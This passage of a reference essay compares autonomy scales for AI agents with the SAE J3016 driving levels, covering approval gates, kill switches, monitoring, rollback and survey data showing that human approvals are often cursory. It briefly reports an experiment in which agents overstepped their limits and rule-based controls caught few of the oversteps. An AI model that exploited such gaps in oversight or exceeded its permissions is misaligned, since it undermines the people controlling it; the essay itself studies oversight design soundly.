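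Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's other examples are ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3. Unlike J3016 levels, these grades describe what each system can do, because the paper defines autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade agents on three other scales, partly because autonomy alone is a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do.

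They don't treat a higher grade as an achievement. They argue that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless the agent's effects are wholly contained and the agent is reliably aligned and limited in what it can do. They suggest that periodic review may be enough for A.1 agents, while A.4 agents may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override them.

### What a company allows

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels "deliberately echoing" J3016. Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), which publishes security guidance for companies. He estimates, from industry surveys and conversations with practitioners, that most organisations using agents have no formal way to classify the agents' autonomy. He offers the scale for discussion and isn't certain the idea is worth developing.

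| CSA level | What the agent may do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give information and recommendations | Checks on output quality and information leaks |
| 1 | Carry out an action after a person approves it | An approval gate before every action |
| 2 | Carry out a plan or batch of actions that a person has approved | Limits to the plan, progress monitoring, pause and rollback |
| 3 | Decide and act within set boundaries | Technical enforcement of the boundaries, escalation, logs |
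| 4 | Act across a broad scope while people watch for anomalies | Continuous monitoring, a kill switch, executive approval |
| 5 | Set its own goals and perhaps change its own behaviour | No adequate controls exist yet |

This scale is easier to apply than the A.0–A.5 scale because most of its levels correspond to something a company can build. At CSA Level 1, software holds each proposed email or command until someone approves it. At CSA Level 3, a company might let an agent approve expenses of up to $1,000 and send larger claims to a person. Reavis insists that software should enforce such limits. A policy that restricts an agent to test systems doesn't keep it out of the live ones if it has a working login for them.

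The CSA scale grades how much autonomy an agent is permitted. Two companies could run the same agent at Levels 1 and 3, and one company could move it from Level 3 to Level 1 during a security incident. A car's owner can't change a feature's J3016 level in this way. Reavis's approach suits agents better, because the organisation that deploys an agent often chooses its tools and permissions. But buyers then can't learn an agent's level from the developer's product page.

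The boundaries at CSA Level 3 are a good counterpart to J3016's operational design domain. An agent that reaches a boundary pauses and asks for guidance. This resembles the request to intervene at J3016 Level 3, except that the car has to keep driving while it waits. Software can often pause safely, but not if, for example, an agent has taken a database offline and hasn't yet started its replacement.

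The comparison with cars fails at Level 4. A J3016 Level 4 car needs nobody to watch it, but a CSA Level 4 agent may need people to watch it around the clock and shut it down quickly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend much the same for A.4. Neither scale requires an agent to bring itself to a safe state, so a human still has to watch it. Someone who knows the driving levels could easily take "Level 4" to mean that an agent needs less supervision than it does.

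Reavis also ties company procedures to the levels. A business owner might approve a CSA Level 1 system and review it once a year, while a Level 4 system would need executive approval and perhaps a weekly review. He recognises that the level alone isn't enough to set the controls, because Level 3 autonomy is riskier over financial transactions than over actions that are easy to reverse. His open questions include whether three levels would be enough, whether an agent should have a different level for each capability, and what an audit would look like.

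### Rules and rollback

The AAM/5C model goes further in translating J3016's terms. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, sets it out as a design for large organisations in which agents run and repair the IT systems. Goujon, an engineer at IBM France, takes the idea of a five-level scale from research on software made up of many small services, and models the criteria for each level on J3016:

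- Level 0: the system starts no actions.
- Level 1: scripts do recurring tasks when a person triggers them.
- Level 2: the system detects problems and recommends actions from a fixed list, and a person decides.
- Level 3: the system carries out actions of low or moderate importance without continuous supervision, and passes anything outside its domain to people.
- Level 4: it also carries out highly important actions within a bounded domain, each with authorisation and a way to reverse it.

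The domain consists of the situations that a company's signed policies cover, rather than road types and weather. Agents are not allowed to act where no policy applies.

Suppose an agent tries to cut a price. A language model proposes the discount, and a separate rules engine checks it against the policy. The engine rejects the discount if it exceeds the limit for that type of product or if the engine's information about the situation is at least a minute old. The agent also reports a score for how well the action fits its goals. A low or missing score can tighten the limit, but a high one never relaxes it, because a compromised agent could invent the score. If the engine approves the discount, another component issues a single-use token, which a checkpoint verifies before the price changes.

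Fallback becomes rollback to a stable state. If the shipping step of an order fails, the system can undo the earlier steps in reverse order or look for another carrier. This is closer to a car's stable stop than the off switch at Knight L5 is, because it deals with half-finished work. It is also harder to guarantee, because some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone. Goujon requires every autonomous action to be reversible, which, read strictly, would rule out sending that email.

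AAM/5C has no counterpart to J3016 Level 5, because even its top level has a bounded domain. The scale is also entirely conceptual, and Goujon reports no measurements. His figure of less than a minute to repair a fault at Level 4 is a target. He calls Level 4 a "research frontier" and doesn't claim it can be reached in every situation.

Some narrower scales also refer to the driving levels. SIRP, a security vendor, proposed six levels for security operations in April 2026, and some scales for coding agents cite self-driving cars. The same level number can mean different things on different scales, even within one field. Goujon reports that Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a group of agents that manage software services and found that it reached level 3 of a similar five-level scale. That level meant detecting incidents early, without finding their cause or fixing them, whereas at AAM/5C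 Level 3 the system carries out some of the fixes.

### What the scales keep and what they drop

The table applies the six-element checklist to the four main schemes.

| J3016 element | Interface | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | CSA (Reavis) | AAM/5C (Goujon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | No; broader tasks help raise the level | No; "all tasks" has no definition | Partly; an approved plan at Level 2 | Partly; running and repairing IT systems |
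| Named monitor | Not one of the three criteria | Partly; clearest at A.1 and A.2 | Partly; clearest at Level 4 | Partly; people supervise at Level 3, though not continuously |
| Named fallback | Left as an open question | The principal, even at A.4 | People, after the agent pauses at Level 3 | Rollback, or people outside the domain |
| Operating domain | Part of the level | Mentioned at A.4 | Boundaries at Level 3 | The situations that signed policies cover |
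| Level of a feature, by design intent | No; whole agent | No; whole system, by capacity | No; set by the organisation's permission | No; system or layer, by meeting criteria |
| Classification without ranking | No; sets the standard of care | Partly; higher isn't better, but needs more oversight | No; sets the strictness of controls | No; Level 4 is the goal |

In all four schemes, as in J3016, a higher number means less human involvement. J3016 leaves the consequences of a level to lawmakers and companies, but the agent scales attach liability, oversight or approval procedures to it, which makes it hard for them to remain neutral classifications. A company that wants lighter controls has a reason to argue for a lower level.

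The four scales keep J3016's concept of an operating domain most fully, probably because companies already restrict software by account, system and spending limit. They keep fallback in part, usually as a request for human help. None of them assigns a level to a feature by its design intent or defines the agent's job as precisely as J3016 defines driving.

J3016 allows the user to stop watching at Level 3, but none of the four agent scales has a level that clearly does the same. Like J3016, AAM/5C has a sharp change between Levels 2 and 3, but its change is from recommending to acting, and a J3016 car already acts at Level 2.

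## Can one number describe an agent, and can anyone check it?

ExxonMobil has an AI agent that could find and repair gaps in its drilling data without supervision, but the company requires a person to approve the riskier repairs. A single level would have to describe either what this agent can do or what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that scales modelled on J3016 often merge the two. The researchers, who all work for ExxonMobil, compare agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a job and still need a manager's approval first.

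The objection applies more to agent scales than to J3016. A J3016 level records what the maker designed a feature to do, and a regulator can decide separately where people may use it, as California did with Drive Pilot. An agent usually comes with no such permit, so a reader could easily take its level to mean both what it was designed to do and where it may be used. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades describe capacity and the Cloud Security Alliance's levels describe permission, so one agent can have different numbers on the two scales without contradiction.

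### Two scales instead of one

Zheng and colleagues rate capability from C1 to C5 and permitted autonomy from A1 to A5.

| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what the agent may do | Person's role under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called | Carry out a small task when a person calls it | Does the work, with the agent as a tool |
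| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Recommend, but take no action | Gives instructions and decides |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that a person has defined | Carry out multi-step work under supervision | Supervises |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step | Sets goals and limits, handles exceptions |
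| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | Make and carry out decisions under agreed policies | Sets policies |

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which limits the autonomy level they can permit, so a C4 agent can have A4 at most. They then consider how much harm the agent could do, whether people could reverse it, who would answer for it and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. If it is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. ExxonMobil uses its existing questionnaires to assess risk and tells other organisations to use their own, so two companies could follow the same procedure and permit different levels.

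The permitted levels are inconsistent in places. An A1 agent may carry out a small task, while an A2 agent may only advise, so the higher level allows less action. A3 covers both an agent that needs approval for each action and one that acts without approval if people can undo what it does.

The drilling-data agent has a supervisor and several specialised sub-agents. When someone asks it to "find and fix data gaps", it looks for the gaps, reads the logs to find the cause and then starts a repair job. Each sub-agent is only C3. Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates the work. It falls short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt.

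ExxonMobil runs this agent at A3 because a bad repair can corrupt other systems that use the data, introduce errors that nobody notices, or waste computing power. A person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can step in. The company considers A2 workable but doesn't go down to it, because staff can check the agent's output against reliable records and reverse its repairs. The ability to reverse repairs is a weaker reason than it seems, since people can't reverse an error they haven't noticed.

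The other system advises engineers at oil and gas fields, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It searches databases, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It is C3, because it sends each query to one specialist sub-agent and doesn't plan open-ended work. ExxonMobil runs it at A2, so it only gives advice. Engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and once equipment is installed down a well, nobody can undo a wrong choice.

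The two cases show that reviewers can keep capability and permission separate. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates and no comparison with a single scale, so it is unknown whether separating the two prevents accidents.

### One agent on several scales

Only the two ExxonMobil ratings in this table come from Zheng and colleagues. The other placements are based on this reference's interpretation of how ExxonMobil runs the drilling-data agent.

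| Scale | Placing | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil capability | C4 | It can plan and complete work from a goal |
| ExxonMobil permission | A3 | It acts under supervision |
| Knight | L4 | The user approves consequential actions |
| CSA | Level 3, or Level 1 for repair jobs alone | It works within limits, but a person approves risky repairs |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 as run, arguably A.4 by capacity | It relies on people for critical decisions, but may not need to |
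| J3016's division of roles | Level 2 | A person has to supervise |

A single agent in a single deployment is rated anywhere from 2 to 4, depending on the scale. Part of the difference arises because the Knight and ExxonMobil scales start at 1 and the others start at 0. The rest arises because the scales measure different things. The agent rates low on J3016's roles because a person has to supervise it, and high on the Knight scale because Feng and colleagues grade user involvement, and this user mostly just gives approvals.

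If ExxonMobil restricted the agent to advice, it would drop to A2 and to CSA Level 0, but it would still be C4.

### What should a level apply to?

The drilling-data agent can read logs all night without doing much harm, but a single repair job could damage other systems. One level for the whole agent doesn't show this difference. J3016 avoids the problem by assigning levels to individual features, but an agent's functions are harder to separate because the same agent may use the same tools for very different requests.

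One solution is to grade each kind of action. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, does this for agents that work in computer security, using five levels adapted from J3016:

- Manual: a person does everything.
- Advisory: the agent recommends, and a person acts.
- Supervised: the agent acts after a person approves each action.
- Conditional: the agent acts within limits, and a person handles exceptions.
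- Independent: the agent acts alone, and a person audits it afterwards.

In a summary for the security training organisation SANS, Zeltser divides actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes independently but need approval for each deletion, because it could permanently delete a real message. If the company has the agent move messages to a recoverable quarantine, it can safely give the agent more autonomy. Each grant of autonomy also has an expiry date and conditions that trigger a review, such as two wrongly removed messages in a quarter or a new model version.

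In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, Yoon (2026), who writes for the software company PostHog, grades the task instead of the agent. The level depends on how easily people can check and undo the work.

| | Costly to undo | Cheap to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to check | PostHog Level 0: the agent assists | PostHog Level 1: a person judges the work |
| Easy to check | PostHog Level 2: the agent does the work, with safety checks before release | PostHog Level 3: the agent works alone |

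For example, a PostHog engineer had an agent rewrite the software that interprets database queries. He barely read the new code, because he could test it automatically. But every query at the company depended on that software, so PostHog first ran the new version alongside the live system and then switched over in stages. ExxonMobil's oil-field adviser would be at PostHog Level 0, since its work is hard to check and a mistake is hard to undo, which is consistent with ExxonMobil's decision to let it only advise.

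Yoon's claim that the right level has "nothing to do with the model" goes too far. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and Yoon expects improved models to check work that currently needs human judgement, which would move some tasks up the scale.

Rules by action or task also depend on people writing them well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review by a model, and others wrote rules in advance based on an action's consequences. The rules blocked fewer of the agent's oversteps than either other method. A matrix like Zeltser's could have the same weakness if its author doesn't foresee what the agent will try.

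Even a level for each task leaves out how many agents a person is running. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that a single ladder mixes up how far someone trusts one agent with how well they can coordinate many. A developer might let one agent work unattended on a hard problem, or closely supervise ten agents doing small jobs. Osmani therefore uses two axes, agency and orchestration. He still calls a single ladder a good reference for people who want one number, and describes six levels of his own.

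### The case for a single number

A company with 20 workflows and five kinds of action could have up to 100 autonomy levels to set and review. One number is much easier to put in a contract, a law or an approval procedure. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with seven experts on driving automation for *A Taxonomic Odyssey* and found that carmakers use the J3016 levels to discuss goals for new models, and policymakers use them to explain the technology to the public.

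Both groups switch to specific features when they need precision. Kim and colleagues found that several carmakers' owner's manuals for Level 2 systems described each system by its brand name instead of its J3016 level. So even in the car industry, the number is useful for discussing a system, but drivers can't learn from it how to use the system.

A simple scale also makes survey questions easier to answer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, first based a survey question for software developers on the Knight levels. Pilot participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. People could use the new scale, although it was less exact about the user's role.

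### Checking the code

An outsider could check some claims about autonomy by reading an agent's code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* tested this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher autonomy on five attributes:

- actions: whether the agent can only talk, use specific tools or run any code
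- environment: whether it works in a restricted space or has access to the computer it runs on
- orchestration: whether its steps are fixed, limited in number or unlimited
- human involvement: whether it always consults the user, does so only at certain points or never does
- observability: whether people can see what it is doing through a dashboard, through logs or not at all

Many scores depend on a particular setting, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". The researchers gave seven of the ten applications the highest autonomy score for human involvement, and eight the highest score for actions. They didn't combine the five scores into one level.

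Code inspection is inexpensive and safer than running an unfamiliar agent. But it can't show how the agent behaves when something unexpected happens, or how a user responds to the agent. It can also give a false impression of human involvement, because one sub-agent may consult the user while others work without supervision. And the inspector needs access to the code, which companies often keep private.

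The study also used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the three raters agreed. If P is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (P − E) / (1 − E), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 overall, which the researchers call substantial. It was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The raters had trouble with actions partly because developers can add their own tools outside AutoGen.

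These figures measure agreement on separate attributes of ten applications. Nobody appears to have published how often independent raters give an agent the same overall level on any of the scales discussed so far. Zheng and colleagues list variation between assessments for future work. Until someone measures this variation, a company can't know whether a different reviewer would have given its agent the same level.

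### What users do with an agent

Code and design documents also can't show how much autonomy people actually give an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this using records of millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

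People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks users were moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Some of the change may have another cause, such as cautious people giving up on the product early or experienced users attempting harder work. Either way, the amount of human involvement in the same product can vary greatly depending on who is using it.

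The agent also affects how much autonomy it exercises. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine an agent's autonomy, and that tests before release can't fully measure it.

Anthropic also had Claude score 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's programming interface, from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A rule that applied stricter controls only at higher autonomy levels would therefore restrict the reminders more than the chemicals, even though the chemicals scored higher for risk. The scores are rough because they are one model's judgements about its own company's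 traffic, and Anthropic treats them as comparisons rather than precise measurements.

Wu and colleagues found a similar influence of the user when they surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. The developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The other 70.3% could reflect measurement error and differences in which activities each developer trusts agents with. The result still weakens the case for schemes that grade the task, because people doing the same kind of work gave their agents very different amounts of autonomy.

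The survey also suggests that approval gates may be poor evidence of human control. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. The answers are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent all developers, but they suggest that an agent can have a gate before every action and still get little supervision. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a sign of what the user wants.

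Under J3016, a driver who falls asleep doesn't change the feature's level. The same rule would work for agents if the level describes the role the developer gives the user. A company would then also need usage data to find out whether people perform that role.

### Criticisms of J3016 that also apply to agents

J3016 Level 3 relies on a person taking over when prompted, and critics have long objected that the person may not respond. Suppose the driver takes over with probability *p*. The car's fallback behaviour matters only when they don't. In that case, a car that switches off leaves nobody driving, causing harm *c*, while a car that keeps control and stops safely gives a benefit *b*. The second design is better on average by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive unless drivers always respond. On this argument, J3016 lacks a level between 3 and 4, for a car that prompts the driver to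 take over but can stop safely if they don't.

The best reply is that J3016 allows such a car without another level. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 car that stops in its lane and turns on its hazard lights when the driver doesn't respond. Level 3 means only that the person is expected to act. But the standard doesn't require this backup, so a buyer can't tell from "Level 3" whether a car has it.

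Agents have the same gap. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" consult the user may wait indefinitely for an answer, or carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. Both versions get the lowest autonomy score for human involvement, but only the one that waits is safe to leave unattended.

A broader criticism is that numbered levels encourage people to think that automation progresses in a straight line, that it simply replaces human work, and that more is better. Kim and colleagues review this criticism and largely accept it. They would describe what a system can do, and under what conditions, separately from what the person must do, which is close to ExxonMobil's separation of capability from permission. For the public, they suggest names such as "assisted driving" and "supervised automation" instead of numbers.

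SAE International says the levels are categories and not a ranking, but people still read the numbers as a ranking. A stronger defence is that a clearly better system is hard to design, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They cite earlier research that tested other names for the J3016 levels and found no best choice for Levels 2, 3 and 4. Names may not be an easy fix for agents either, since the Knight options that confused people in Wu and colleagues' pilot were based on named roles.
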